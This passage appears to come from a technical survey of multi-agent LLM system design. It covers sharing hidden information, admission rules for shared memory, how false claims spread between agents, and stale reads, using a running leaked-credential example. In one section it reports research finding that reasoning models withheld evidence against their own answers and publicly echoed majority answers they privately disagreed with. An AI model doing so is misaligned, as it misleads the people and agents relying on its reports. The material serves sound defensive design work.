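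A group of agents can fail because nobody mentions a necessary fact, or because the agents share it and still draw the wrong conclusion. To distinguish these causes, Li and colleagues made every agent disclose all its information in its first message. This raised GPT-4.1's score on 18 tasks from 3.7% to 92.6%. The agents could usually reach the right answer once they had the facts, so their main failure was not sharing them.

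| What the agents do | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss as usual | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Discuss while another agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Exchange facts and objections, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Disclose everything in the first message | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Full disclosure was easy here because each agent held about eight short facts. The login agent may have read a hundred thousand log lines, and sending all of them would fill the other agents' contexts. It has to choose which lines to report, and the agents in these tests went wrong when choosing what to report.

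#### Exchange, then decide

Li and colleagues' structured protocol, the third row of the table, asks each agent to select a little at a time:

1. In the first exchange round, each agent shares one or two facts that bear on the decision. It also gives one reason why the option currently in the lead may be wrong.
2. In the second exchange round, the agents do the same again, now with the others' facts in view.
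3. Each agent summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, then votes.

The protocol doesn't tell agents that anyone else has different information. It also raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, from 4.3% to 74.3%. In the leaked-credential example, "no leak" starts in the lead at 95%. When the permissions agent is asked why that may be wrong, the obvious answer is the permission change, which it might otherwise have left out as too weak to mention.

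### Whether newer models still need help

HiddenBench's results come from models released in 2025 or earlier. *Proxifield* (Tambwekar, Feng and colleagues, 2026) ran an extended set of 80 tasks on three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 in August and September 2026. With plain discussion, these models scored much higher than the 2025 average, but still well below their own scores when given all the facts.

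| Qwen3.5 model, by total parameters | Plain discussion | Shared board | Proxifield | All facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 billion | 57.0% | 76.8% | 65.8% | 85.9% |
| 122 billion | 49.8% | 67.0% | 64.4% | 90.7% |
| 397 billion | 72.6% | 77.9% | 81.1% | 94.0% |

With the shared board, every agent must write a report each round, and the system condenses and checks each report before adding it. In Proxifield, each agent states its provisional answer, its reasons and what it still needs to know. Software compares those needs with the other agents' information and sends each request to the agent most likely to have the answer. The smaller models did better with the board, probably because agents only have to report, while Proxifield depends on an agent recognising what it lacks. Tambwekar and colleagues ran all the models with reasoning switched off, so the figures may understate what the models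 can do, though some evidence suggests that reasoning makes group discussion worse.

That evidence comes from *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, on a task in which a panel chooses between two job candidates. In each round, an agent published a recommendation and could disclose one private note. The experimenters also asked for its answer privately, in a separate query, to measure how often an agent published the majority's answer when its private answer had been different.

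They also derived a condition for when a small correct minority can grow. Let *c* be the probability that an agent facing a contrary majority publishes the majority's answer, and *a* the probability that it then adopts that answer in private too. Let γ be the net rate at which open dissent moves agents to the right answer. In each round, the minority loses members at rate *ca* and gains them at rate (1 − *c*)γ. It grows if

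(1 − *c*)γ > *ca*, or equivalently *c* < γ / (γ + *a*).

For example, if *a* is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, the minority can win only if agents withhold their dissent less than about 55% of the time. The model treats every answer as either right or wrong and does not represent evidence, so it underestimates how often a group recovers when an agent discloses a decisive fact.

Agents told to give their honest answer even if everyone else disagreed withheld dissent less and gained more from discussion than agents told to value cohesion. But in a follow-up with four models, forcing agents always to publish their private answer helped only GPT-4o mini, the one model whose public and private answers had differed. The other models had a different problem. Reasoning models tended to disclose notes that supported their own answer and withhold notes that counted against it. They also adopted the majority's answer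 more readily in private, and discussion helped them more when the experimenters turned reasoning off. A prompt that asks only for an honest conclusion will not address this selective disclosure, so designers should also ask for the evidence against the conclusion.

#### Asking for the missing fact

Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, add a controller that decides what to ask for next. Before each turn, every agent reports a probability for each possible answer. The controller combines these reports with estimates of whether the last message added a new fact or repeated old ones. Its simplest version follows fixed rules:

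- If the group is confident but the recent evidence is weak, the controller asks for a challenge to the leading answer.
- If the agents disagree strongly, it asks for an explanation of the disagreement.
- If the discussion has become repetitive, it asks for one new fact.
- Otherwise, it asks for a short piece of evidence that supports or rules out an option.

Requests to challenge or explain go to the agent whose estimate is furthest from the group's. Requests for evidence go to the agent that has spoken least, on the assumption that it has the most left to report.

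Across 12 models, this version averaged 83% on HiddenBench, compared with 26% when agents spoke in a fixed order without a controller. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, improved by a similar amount, from 43.1% to 100%. On 11 of the 12 models, the best version of the controller also matched or beat agents that had all the facts. However, those agents answered without discussion, so the controlled groups had more chances to work through the evidence.

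Some of the improvement may come from the prompts. Consilience lists "information visible only to you" under its own heading, whereas ordinary HiddenBench agents aren't told which of their facts are private. In Li and colleagues' tests, telling GPT-4.1 agents that they held different information raised their accuracy by only about 13 points, so the label is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. Adding the label takes almost no work, though, and most companies know which agent reads which log.

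Babu and colleagues removed the requests one at a time to see which mattered. Averaged over the controllers, accuracy fell by 4.6 points without the general request for evidence, 3.8 points without the request for a new fact, and 1.2 points without the challenge. Removing the request to explain a disagreement did not lower accuracy. In a separate test on one small model, choosing the speaker by these rules was slightly better than taking turns on one measure and slightly worse on the other. A team without a controller could therefore probably get much of the benefit by asking each agent in turn for one relevant fact that nobody has mentioned.

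Babu and colleagues also offer a statistical guarantee about the controller's next request. It limits, with a chosen probability, how much worse that request is than the best one available, as judged by the system's own score for the state of the discussion. The guarantee doesn't cover the final answer. Checking it requires trying every possible request before committing to one, which takes many extra model calls. Without the check, the fixed rules still average about 82% on the same 12 models.

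### When to send a message

The agents in these experiments took turns until the discussion ended. Agents that monitor a live service have no such schedule and must decide whether each new finding is worth reporting.

#### Joint intentions

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque gave an influential answer in *Teamwork* (1991), part of their joint intentions theory. Members of a team are jointly committed to a goal if they mutually believe that they haven't yet achieved it and that they all want to. Each must keep working towards the goal until they mutually believe that it is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant. If one member privately discovers that any of these is true, it acquires the goal of making the discovery mutually believed.

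Suppose the four agents are jointly committed to finding out who made the strange login, and the login agent receives proof that it was an employee on a business trip. If the login agent moved on to other work without telling the others, the permissions agent would keep searching its records and the operations agent would stay on alert. Under the theory, the login agent has to tell them what it learned.

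Mutual belief here is the counterpart of common knowledge, so unreliable messages cannot create it. But the theory only requires an agent to aim for mutual belief, and in practice a message with an acknowledgement is often enough. A more important limit is that the duty to speak applies only when a goal has ended. A strange login that merely makes a leak more likely doesn't establish that, so the theory doesn't strictly oblige the login agent to report it. The facts that go unshared in hidden-profile tasks are also this kind of inconclusive evidence.

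#### STEAM and the cost of silence

Milind Tambe built joint intentions into software called STEAM, which he described in *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997). One of his test cases was a company of simulated helicopter pilots. Before the pilots used STEAM, a scout crashed into a hillside on its way to inspect a position, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report.

Announcing everything would prevent such failures, but messages take time and, for a military team, may reveal its position. STEAM therefore compares the cost of a message with the expected cost of silence. Let *B* be the benefit of the team's action, *C* the cost of sending the message, *M* the cost of miscoordination, and τ the probability that the others don't already have the information. If the agent sends the message, the expected value is *B* − *C*. If it stays silent, the expected value is *B* − τ*M*.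 It should send the message when

τ*M* > *C*.

Suppose the operations agent has just cut off access to an account and must decide whether to tell the login agent. Sending a message takes the equivalent of one minute's work. If the login agent doesn't know about the cut-off, it will spend 30 minutes investigating failed logins by the account's rightful owner. If there is a 40% chance that it doesn't know, staying silent wastes an average of 0.4 × 30 = 12 minutes, so the operations agent should send the message. If the login agent checks the shared store before every investigation, that chance might be only 2%. Staying silent then wastes an average of 0.6 minutes, so the message isn't worth sending. The break-even chance is 1/30, or about 3.3%.

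The rule depends on an accurate estimate of τ, and hidden-profile failures seem to occur when agents act as if τ were close to zero. If the true chance in this example were 90% and the operations agent put it at 2%, it would save one minute and lose an average of 27. A safer default is to set τ near 100% for anything an agent has read in a log that only it can see, until the agent's report of it is on record. The calculation is more useful for repeats and routine updates, which other agents may well have seen.

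#### Estimating what teammates know

*CoBel-World* (2025) uses a language model to make estimates of this kind for teams of simulated household robots. Each agent keeps a structured record of the objects and rooms it has seen and of what its teammates probably know and intend. The language model updates both parts after each observation or message. The agent then sends a message if it finds a likely conflict, such as two robots about to fetch the same object. In tests on transporting objects and doing household chores, the teams communicated less and finished sooner than teams using earlier methods.

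This suits tasks where the main danger is that two agents' plans will conflict. It is riskier for sharing evidence, because an agent that wrongly records that a teammate already knows something won't report it, and the teammate can't correct a record it never sees. A designer can reduce the risk by basing the record on which entries each agent has read.

### A reporting template

These findings suggest giving every agent a short form to fill in when it finds something and at the end of each monitoring period. In the leaked-credential example, three of the reports might look like this:

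| Field | Login agent | Permissions agent | Advisory agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Login to the billing account from a country where nobody has used it before | The billing account gained the right to export customer records | Warning about a strange login to the billing account |
| Source | Login log, read directly | Permissions log, read directly | Login agent's entry in the shared store |
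| Time | Event at 09:14, read at 09:15 | Event at 09:20, read at 09:22 | Event at 09:14, entry read at 09:25 |
| Confidence | Log is reliable; such a login is 6 times as likely with a leak | Log is reliable; such a change is 4 times as likely with a leak | No new evidence beyond the login agent's entry |
| What would change the estimate | Proof that the account's owner is travelling | An approved request for the change | A report of the leak from an independent source |

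The *observation* should contain what the agent saw and leave its conclusion for later. "Suspicious activity on the billing account" would not distinguish the login from the permission change. Each agent should also include the strongest fact it has against its own current estimate, since reasoning models tend to leave that out.

Without the *source* field, the advisory agent's repeat of an earlier claim would look like a third piece of evidence. Naming the source is better than showing how many agents hold a fact. In tests of group memory, *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) found that a model gave facts more weight when labels attributed them to more members of the group, a bias that psychologists have also found in people. The system still has to check a claim before other agents rely on it, because naming the source doesn't make the claim true.

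The *time* field separates when something happened from when the agent read about it. In the *confidence* field, the agent reports how reliable the observation is and how strongly it points to a leak. In Consilience, each agent instead gives a probability for every possible answer, summarizes the evidence in one sentence and says whether it needs more information. These probabilities help reveal disagreement, but Babu and colleagues don't assume they are accurate. Each probability also combines the agent's own evidence with everything it has heard from others, which makes it easy to count the same evidence twice.

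The last field also serves as a request. An agent that has the travel bookings may have no reason to mention an employee's trip until it reads that a trip would explain the login. Proxifield matches needs to information, so it could send the request to that agent automatically.

An agent with nothing unusual to report should still return the form and state which records it checked and for what period. Otherwise, the coordinator can't tell whether the agent found nothing unusual, stopped working, or left out a finding it considered too minor to mention.

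The form also works best if agents submit it before anyone proposes an answer. One protocol in *MASBench* makes agents label each part of a message as a question, evidence or a final answer, so software can read the parts separately. The dialogue ends as soon as either agent marks a final answer, even if its partner still has evidence to report. The coordinator of the four monitoring agents should wait for every report, or for a fixed deadline, before it accepts any conclusion about a leak. If one finding already justifies cutting off access, that step shouldn't have to wait for the other reports.

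## Keeping false claims from becoming shared beliefs

Agents will sometimes report false claims. In the leaked-credential example, the advisory agent might misread an outside bulletin and report that hackers have broken into the company's login provider. If that claim enters the shared store, the other three agents can act on it and repeat it in their own reports. Designers can limit the damage with an admission rule, which determines whether a claim may enter the store, and with checks on messages, which limit how far a claim spreads between agents.

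### How one source comes to look like two

When the advisory agent repeats the login alert in its own words, an agent that counts entries finds two reports of trouble, but both come from the same line in the login log. If that line is wrong, the repetition makes the error look better supported.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that built HiddenBench, measured how often this repetition occurs in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*. They ran groups of agents that could write anything to a shared store, with and without letting them read it. With Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's July 2026 model, agents submitted 8.3 claims per run when they could read the store and 2.2 when they couldn't, so about three quarters of the claims depended on reading it. But the number of false claims written over 60 runs hardly changed, at 28 with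 reading and 27 without. The agents had mostly picked up the falsehoods from their own sources, and reading the store increased agreement among them.

Agents don't reliably say when they are repeating something. Every agent had instructions to name any stored claim it relied on, yet agents running on a small Qwen model named none in 78 claims. A store therefore needs its own log of what each agent has read. The log shows that the advisory agent had read the login alert before writing a similar warning, though this doesn't prove that the agent copied the alert.

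### The Correlated Promotion Benchmark

The September 2026 paper by Li and colleagues introduces the Correlated Promotion Benchmark, which tests admission rules on a team of six agents as they work for six rounds with one shared store. The scenarios are fictional, so the experimenters know which claims are true and which sources copy others. In one scenario, an agent reads that a county board has appointed Petra Kyle as its head, while another reads that the board chose Maro Dain. Two rounds later, a third agent receives an official record that confirms Kyle's appointment.

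In each round, the agents read their sources and the store, then submit one-sentence claims. The admission rule has four possible outcomes: admit the claim, request more evidence, keep the claim private or abstain. The other agents see only admitted claims. At the end, a separate model called the consumer answers a question using the store alone.

When the store held one false claim and no competing true claim, the consumer repeated the falsehood in 97% to 99% of probes, depending on the model family. The consumer had no other source, and its instructions described the stored claims as vetted, so a model with its own evidence might do better. But many agents in real systems are in the same position as the consumer. The operations agent reads no logs, so if the store wrongly says that a key has leaked, the agent has nothing to check the claim against.

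A competing true claim helped a lot. With one true claim and one false claim, the consumer gave only the false answer in 15% of 160 probes and gave both answers in another 46. The protection was weaker with one true claim and three or more false ones, where the consumer gave only a false answer in 42% of probes, though there were just 24 of these. All the cases with competing claims came from one type of scenario, in which an official confirmation arrived later.

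#### Four rules compared

Li and colleagues tested eight rules on four models, with 100 scenarios per model: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5. The table gives the range across the four models for five of the rules, including unrestricted sharing, which admits everything, for comparison. It leaves out the rule that admits nothing and two variants of the independence check that made the same decisions as the check itself on three of the models.

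| Admission rule | False claims admitted | True claims admitted | Consumer gives a false answer | Consumer gives the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 100% | 100% | 32–47% | 65–77% |
| Majority vote | 11–100% | 10–96% | 34–45% | 62–77% |
| Model judge | 33–100% | 32–100% | 19–45% | 40–78% |
| Independence check | 12–31% | 5–13% | 11–18% | 17% |
| Source-type gate | 12–16% | 13–48% | 6–9% | 58–65% |

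The last column covers only scenarios that contain a true answer.

**Majority vote** admits a claim if at least one cited source supports it and no visible source contradicts it. This stops few falsehoods, because a false claim usually cites the false source that produced it. On Llama, the vote admitted only 11% of false claims, but the consumer still gave false answers in 45% of runs. Llama agents submitted the same falsehoods repeatedly, and one admitted copy was enough to mislead the consumer. A rule that refuses most false claims can therefore be much less safe than it looks.

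A **model judge** is a language model that reads the claim, its cited sources and the current store before choosing an action. Qwen admitted every claim and Gemma nearly every one. Llama and Claude Opus 5 refused more than half of the false claims, but they refused true claims at about the same rate, so they were no better than the other two at telling true claims from false ones.

The **independence check** merges near-duplicate sources and admits a claim only if at least two sources remain. It kept out many false claims but rejected an even larger share of true ones. It admitted nothing in the 60 scenarios where each agent had its own sources, even though in some of those scenarios a second agent had independent support for a true claim. The check examined only the sources cited in each submitted claim, so support reported by another agent didn't count. A store could avoid this by collecting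 all the reports on a claim before applying the check.

Rewording also defeats a check that compares text. The independence check always rejected a word-for-word copy of a false source, but it counted a reworded copy as a second source, and the consumer then gave the false answer in 68% of runs. In the leaked-credential example, the advisory agent's paraphrase could pass such a check too.

#### The source-type gate

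The gate admits a claim if a recent, authoritative source supports it and nothing visible contradicts it. If a contradiction is unresolved, the gate abstains. Otherwise, it waits for better evidence. It had the lowest rate of false answers on every model, and the consumer could still answer most questions correctly. It does well because it doesn't count how many agents agree. One entry in an official register can be enough to admit a claim, but a web rumour isn't admitted even if ten agents repeat it.

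The gate's protection depends entirely on the source label. Li and colleagues gave agents a false claim and a reworded copy of it. When both were labeled as web text, the gate kept them out and the consumer never repeated them. When the copy was labeled as a register document, the consumer repeated the false claim in 70% of runs. The gate did not detect in either case that one source had copied the other.

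For the four monitoring agents, ordinary software should attach the label when it fetches the data. The program that reads the login log can mark its output "login log, read directly", and the language model should not be able to change that label. If the advisory agent could write its own labels, it might label a forum post as an official bulletin, either by mistake or because someone had manipulated the agent. A correct label does not protect against errors in the log itself.

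The gate also excludes useful information that has no official source. In scenarios where agents needed an ordinary background fact to understand a later report, the consumer answered none of the questions correctly with the gate in place. A store can reduce this loss by keeping such claims in a separate section clearly marked as unverified.

#### The limits of detecting copies

Better detection of copies would help only up to a point, because two sources can reach the same wrong conclusion without copying each other. On two models, Li and colleagues tested an ideal version of the independence check, with perfect information about which sources were copies. It rejected every copy, reworded or not, but when two independent sources supported the same false claim, it admitted the claim in 95% of runs.

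Li and colleagues also tested parts of two published memory systems. Mem0 merges new entries with similar stored ones. With Gemma agents, it merged 67% of admitted claims, but the consumer gave false answers as often as with an ordinary store because merging still left one copy of each false claim. A-MemGuard checks whether a claim is consistent with its cited sources and with nearby entries. It rejected none of the false claims on two models, 1% on a third and 18% on a fourth, because most of them cited a source that supported them.

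Some evidence suggests that better rules are possible. In a second part of the benchmark, built from public fact-checking data, two simple trained classifiers chose the intended action about 65% of the time, compared with 37% for the best fixed rule. The classifiers needed all the evidence on a claim at once, so Li and colleagues couldn't run them in the live test. The intended actions also came from a rule the experimenters wrote, which may favour a classifier trained on that rule's decisions.

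### What a governed store records

An admission rule relies on information about each claim, much of which agents also need when they read the entry later. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) describes every write as five items: the agent that wrote it, the content, who may see it, its place in time and its provenance. Later entries can replace earlier ones, and markers show where two entries conflict.

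In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) also ask what gives an entry authority over an action, whether anyone can revise the entry, and whether the system can undo its effects. They consider limiting how long an entry can be used, because a stored permission can otherwise remain in force long after a user meant it to lapse. In the 435 works they reviewed, researchers had paid more attention to collecting and retrieving information than to governing or withdrawing it.

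Applied to the advisory agent's warning, these ideas might give the following record.

| What the store records | Advisory agent's warning | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | Advisory agent, with the identity added by the store | One agent writing in another's name |
| Provenance | Derived from the login agent's 09:15 entry | Counting the login twice |
| Access | All four agents may read it; the advisory agent may not mark it as confirmed | An agent that reads outside text approving its own claims |
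| Status | Unverified | Treating a warning as an established fact |
| Expiry | Lapses at 10:25 unless an agent renews it | An old alarm influencing later decisions |
| Conflicts | Link to any entry that explains or contradicts the login | One side of a dispute disappearing |
| Permitted use | May prompt an investigation but not cut off access | A weak claim triggering a drastic action |

#### A test on a running service

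Margalit and colleagues tested their own commercial service, MemClaw, without comparing it with other systems. To test provenance, they wrote 50 chains of four entries, with each entry derived from the one before, and recovered every chain with the correct writer at each step. Such chains make it possible to withdraw a false claim and everything that depends on it, but it is still an open question whether agents would use them that way. The store in the Correlated Promotion Benchmark allowed claims to be contested and replaced, but none of the tested rules contested or replaced any, and all 1,695 false claims that entered the store stayed there.

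Access control failed on one route, where an agent that should have been limited to its own team's entries could fetch another team's entry by its identifier. The service had identified the agent but checked only that the entry belonged to the same customer. The operator fixed the fault the next day, and the service blocked all 36 forbidden requests in a repeat test. An access rule has to apply on every route to an entry, including searches and direct requests.

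The store may miss contradictions because it filters out duplicates first. When it accepted two contradictory claims, it marked the older one as outdated in all 90 cases, within about six seconds. But the duplicate filter had already rejected 206 of the 400 writes. Many of these were exact duplicates produced by the test itself, so the figure overstates the problem. Still, a filter that compares wording may discard "the billing key is revoked" as a repeat of "the billing key is active" because only one word differs. The store should check for contradictions before it removes duplicates.

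Replacing an older claim with a newer one works when something has changed, such as when an active key is revoked, but it is a poor general rule for deciding what is true. If an agent makes a mistake at 09:30 about an event at 09:14, the later entry should not replace a correct earlier one. Keeping both entries with their sources lets a reader compare them, which greatly reduced false answers in the benchmark. Correct entries can also go out of date while agents are still using them, which requires separate controls.

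### How a false claim spreads between agents

Even if the store rejects a false claim, agents can pass it on in messages. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, measured this in six common software frameworks for building agent teams. They gave one agent a plausible but outdated notice about a data source and counted how many agents came to state or rely on it. In five frameworks, every agent in the team of three or four did so. In the sixth, an average of 89.2% of agents did. Some teams included a reviewer, which did not reliably stop the error.

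#### Deriving the threshold

Xie and colleagues model the spread in much the same way as epidemiologists model an infection. Let *sᵢ*(*t*) be the probability that agent *i* has adopted the false claim by round *t*. The adoption rate β is the probability that an agent adopts the claim from one message by an agent that already holds it. The correction rate δ is the probability that an agent which holds the claim drops it in a given round. The model is

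*sᵢ*(*t* + 1) = (1 − δ)*sᵢ*(*t*) + (1 − *sᵢ*(*t*)) × [1 − ∏*ⱼ*(1 − β*sⱼ*(*t*))],

where the product covers every agent *j* whose messages agent *i* reads. The first part is the chance that agent *i* already held the claim and kept it. The second is the chance that it did not hold the claim and adopted it from at least one of the others.

Suppose there are six agents, each reads the other five, and each has the same small probability *s* of holding the claim. An agent adopts it from any one of the others with probability β*s*. Because *s* is small, the chance of adopting it from two at once is negligible, so the total is about 5β*s*. Meanwhile the agent loses δ*s* through correction. The probability in the next round is therefore about

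(1 − δ + 5β)*s*.

The claim spreads if the number in brackets is greater than 1, which happens when 5β > δ.

For other networks, a number called the spectral radius, ρ, replaces the 5. To calculate it, write the network as a square table with a 1 wherever one agent reads another's messages and a 0 everywhere else. The spectral radius is the largest eigenvalue of that table in absolute size, and it measures how strongly the network can amplify a small signal that keeps circulating. If every agent reads the same number of others, ρ equals that number. The general condition for early growth is

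βρ > δ.

#### A worked example with six agents

Xie and colleagues estimated an adoption rate of 0.37 and a correction rate of 0.025 for a fully connected group. Their estimates come from five agents passing on a meaningless codeword, so applying them to six agents and a false claim is only an illustration. They found roughly similar rates when they fitted the model to planted false claims in two frameworks where all agents read one another. The adoption rates there were 0.36 and 0.27, and the correction rates were 0.01 or less.

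With six fully connected agents, βρ is 0.37 × 5 = 1.85, or 74 times the correction rate of 0.025. At first, the expected number of agents holding the false claim grows by a factor of 1 − 0.025 + 1.85 = 2.825 each round. If one agent starts with the claim, the full formula predicts that on average 47% of the group will hold it after one round and 80% after two.

The table shows how different measures change early growth. In the ring, each agent reads only its two neighbours, so ρ is 2. The message filter prevents 80% of adoptions, and the stronger correction makes half of the agents holding the claim drop it each round.

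| Measure | β | ρ | δ | Growth per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 5 | 0.025 | ×2.83 |
| Ring instead of full connection | 0.37 | 2 | 0.025 | ×1.72 |
| Stronger correction | 0.37 | 5 | 0.5 | ×2.35 |
| Message filter | 0.074 | 5 | 0.025 | ×1.35 |
| Filter and stronger correction | 0.074 | 5 | 0.5 | ×0.87 |
| Ring, filter and stronger correction | 0.074 | 2 | 0.5 | ×0.65 |

Removing links slows the spread of a false claim. In the ring, about 40% of the group holds the claim after two rounds, half as many as with full connection. But removing links can't stop the spread here, because even two agents that read each other have a spectral radius of 1, and 0.37 is still far above 0.025. Fewer links also slow true warnings.

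Checking messages before agents read them has a larger effect, although a filter alone would have to stop almost 99% of adoptions to bring the fully connected group below the threshold. Correction alone can't do this, because the correction rate is a probability and would have to exceed 1.85. Filtering and correction work together because the filter reduces new adoptions to a level that correction can keep up with.

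#### Where the threshold misleads

The threshold predicts whether a false claim would keep growing in a network where messages can circulate, not how many agents will hold it at the end of a short task. In a one-way chain, each agent reads only the previous agent's messages, so nothing circulates, the spectral radius is zero, and the condition predicts no sustained growth. Yet a claim that starts with the first agent can still pass down the whole chain once, and in Xie and colleagues' two chain frameworks it reached 89% and 100% of the agents.

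The model also assumes that each message is a separate chance to persuade the reader and that the two rates stay constant. Agents built on the same language model may well make the same mistake about the same message, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Xie and colleagues describe the threshold as a theoretical aid, not a calibrated prediction of risk.

### Errors that start at a coordinator

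How far an error spreads depends on which agent makes it first, as well as on the number of links. Xie and colleagues tested two frameworks in which workers communicate through a central coordinator. When the error started with the coordinator, it reached every agent in both frameworks. When it started with a worker, the infection rate was 15.9% in one framework and 9.7% in the other.

The low infection rates for workers' errors and the complete spread of the coordinator's errors have the same cause: workers' reports have to pass through the coordinator. If the login agent misreads a date, the coordinator can compare the report with the log entry and refuse to forward it. If the coordinator misreads the date, it sends the error straight to all four agents, and no other program checks it first. The complete spread of the coordinator's errors is therefore consistent with the finding by Kim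 and colleagues that errors caused less extra work in teams with a coordinator than among independent agents.

A coordinator therefore needs a check that doesn't depend on its own summary. For example, before the operations agent cuts off access, it could open the original log entries that the coordinator cites. This adds one step to a serious action and doesn't slow routine messages.

Checking early also saves work. When Xie and colleagues corrected the error at step two in one framework, an average of 1.0 round of work was already contaminated, compared with 3.9 rounds when they corrected it at step six. These figures show how much work the team may have to redo. They don't prove that late corrections fail more often, because the number of contaminated rounds rises almost automatically with delay.

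### Tracing claims through messages

Xie and colleagues built a layer of software that checks messages on their way between agents. It leaves the team's structure unchanged and keeps a lineage graph, which is a record of each claim, its source and its links to other claims. The layer handles a message as follows:

1. A language model splits the message into atomic claims, each of which is a single statement that the system can check by itself.
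2. A smaller model compares each claim with those already confirmed. It marks a claim green if they imply it, red if they contradict it and yellow if they do neither.
3. Depending on the mode, the system either labels yellow claims as uncertain or checks them against outside evidence.
4. If any claim is red, the system returns the message to its sender with the conflicting evidence and asks for a new version. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it removes the claim and sends the rest.

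Agents can pass a yellow claim to one another, but the layer does not record it as confirmed, however often they repeat it. If three agents repeat a yellow warning from the advisory agent, each repetition is still yellow. This prevents the agents' agreement on a false claim from counting as evidence for it.

Xie and colleagues tested the layer by planting false claims in three frameworks, under three conditions each. On average, the final result was free of the planted error in 89% to 94% of runs, depending on the mode, compared with 32% when agents only reviewed their own messages.

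| Mode | Which uncertain claims it verifies | Runs without final infection | Tokens per safe result | Time per safe result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review only | None | 32% | 12,700 | 92 seconds |
| Speed | None | 89% | 21,200 | 150 seconds |
| Balanced | Those from coordinators and similar agents | 93% | 30,800 | 180 seconds |
| Strict | All | 94% | 57,600 | 218 seconds |

The abstract's "at least 89%" refers to these averages. Individual results varied widely, and in the worst of the nine settings, the Speed mode kept the final result clean in only 58.3% of runs. The system also verified claims against a knowledge base that Xie and colleagues had built. A company may have no such reference for its most important question, such as whether a stranger has its key.

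Speed mode got most of the benefit without outside verification, so comparing claims with confirmed ones and blocking contradictions seems to matter most. In further tests, detecting a false claim did almost nothing if the other agents still received it. When Xie and colleagues removed the step that blocks and returns messages, the layer still used many tokens on checking, but only 3.1% of runs ended without infection, compared with 2.2% with no protection at all.

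Infection shouldn't be the only measure of a defence. Two existing defences kept the final result clean in 79% and 76% of runs, but the result was both clean and usable in only 11% and 16% of runs, because the defences had often interrupted the work. Speed mode produced a clean and usable result in 88% of runs.

The layer doesn't necessarily bring a team below the threshold. In one framework, Speed mode cut the estimated adoption rate from 0.42 to 0.07 and the average final share of infected agents from 80% to 18%, but the fitted model still predicted that the claim would keep spreading, though slowly. The tasks finished before it had reached most of the team, so a service that runs for weeks would also need a way to find and withdraw false claims.

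### Group size and collective bias

A group can settle on a shared answer even when no agent introduces a false claim. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (*PNAS*, August 2026), Flint, Aiello and colleagues studied how this depends on the number of agents. They used a naming game in which two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, and nobody tells it to seek agreement across the whole group.

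Flint and colleagues tested four models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, on eleven word pairs. To simulate large groups with less computation, they first recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history, then drew the agents' choices from those probabilities. Running the models directly gave closely matching results.

Interaction could strengthen or reverse a preference that single agents already had, or create one where they were neutral. For example, a single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Such reversals are possible because an agent's first choice, made with no history, is a poor predictor of how it will respond after several encounters. Groups of different models could also settle on opposite words, as when Qwen and Phi groups chose "her" and GPT-4o and Llama groups chose "his", although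 single agents had nearly identical preferences.

Larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the chance that the group settled on "African" rose with its size:

| Number of agents | Groups that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In a small group, a few chance matches early on can decide the outcome. In a large group, these chance matches average out, so the outcome depends on how the model typically responds to past encounters. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. In a few cases, large groups never agreed.

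Neither word was correct, so the study doesn't show that larger groups are more likely to believe false facts. All the agents in a group also used the same model, and any agent could meet any other. The closest parallel in risk assessment is probably a choice the evidence doesn't settle, such as whether to call an alert "medium" or "high" when the written definitions allow both. A hundred copies of one model might agree on "medium" every time because of how that model responds to its peers. Their agreement would be weak evidence of the actual danger, and a trial with three agents might not reveal the bias. Designers should test a group at the size they plan to use, and define risk labels precisely enough that agents don't have to invent a convention.

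## Keeping the shared store current while agents work

In the leaked-credential example, the operations agent may read a low probability of a leak, spend half a minute preparing an action, and carry it out after new evidence has raised the estimate. Engineers call it a stale read when an agent uses a value that another agent has changed since the first one read it. Databases have protected against stale reads for decades, but their designers assumed operations would finish in milliseconds.

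### Why slow generation makes stale reads likelier

*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) divides an agent's work on shared data into three phases. In the read phase, the agent copies the values it needs from the store. In the generation phase, the language model works out what to write or which tool to call. In the write phase, the runtime (the software that runs the agents) saves the result in a single step. Other agents can change the original values in the store during generation.

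The risk grows with the length of the generation phase. Suppose other agents change an entry once a minute on average, at random moments. The probability of at least one change within *t* minutes is then 1 − *e*⁻ᵗ. This is less than 0.01% for a 5-millisecond database operation, 39% for 30 seconds of generation, and 86% for two minutes. Lyu and colleagues point out that agents also read widely. An agent may search an entire code repository before it writes a single line, so many entries could change in the meantime.

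### A permission grant based on an old estimate

Suppose an employee has requested access to payroll records for the billing account. The operations agent may grant such requests unless the probability of a leak is above 50%, the level at which the group investigates. The estimate in the store already includes the odd permission change, but not yet the strange login, because the coordinator is still checking that report.

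| Time | Operations agent | Leak estimate in the store |
|---|---|---|
| 09:24:00 | Reads the estimate | 17%, version 7 |
| 09:24:05 | Starts drafting the grant | 17%, version 7 |
| 09:24:20 | Still drafting | Rises to 56%, version 8, when the coordinator adds the login |
| 09:24:40 | Submits the grant | 56%, version 8 |

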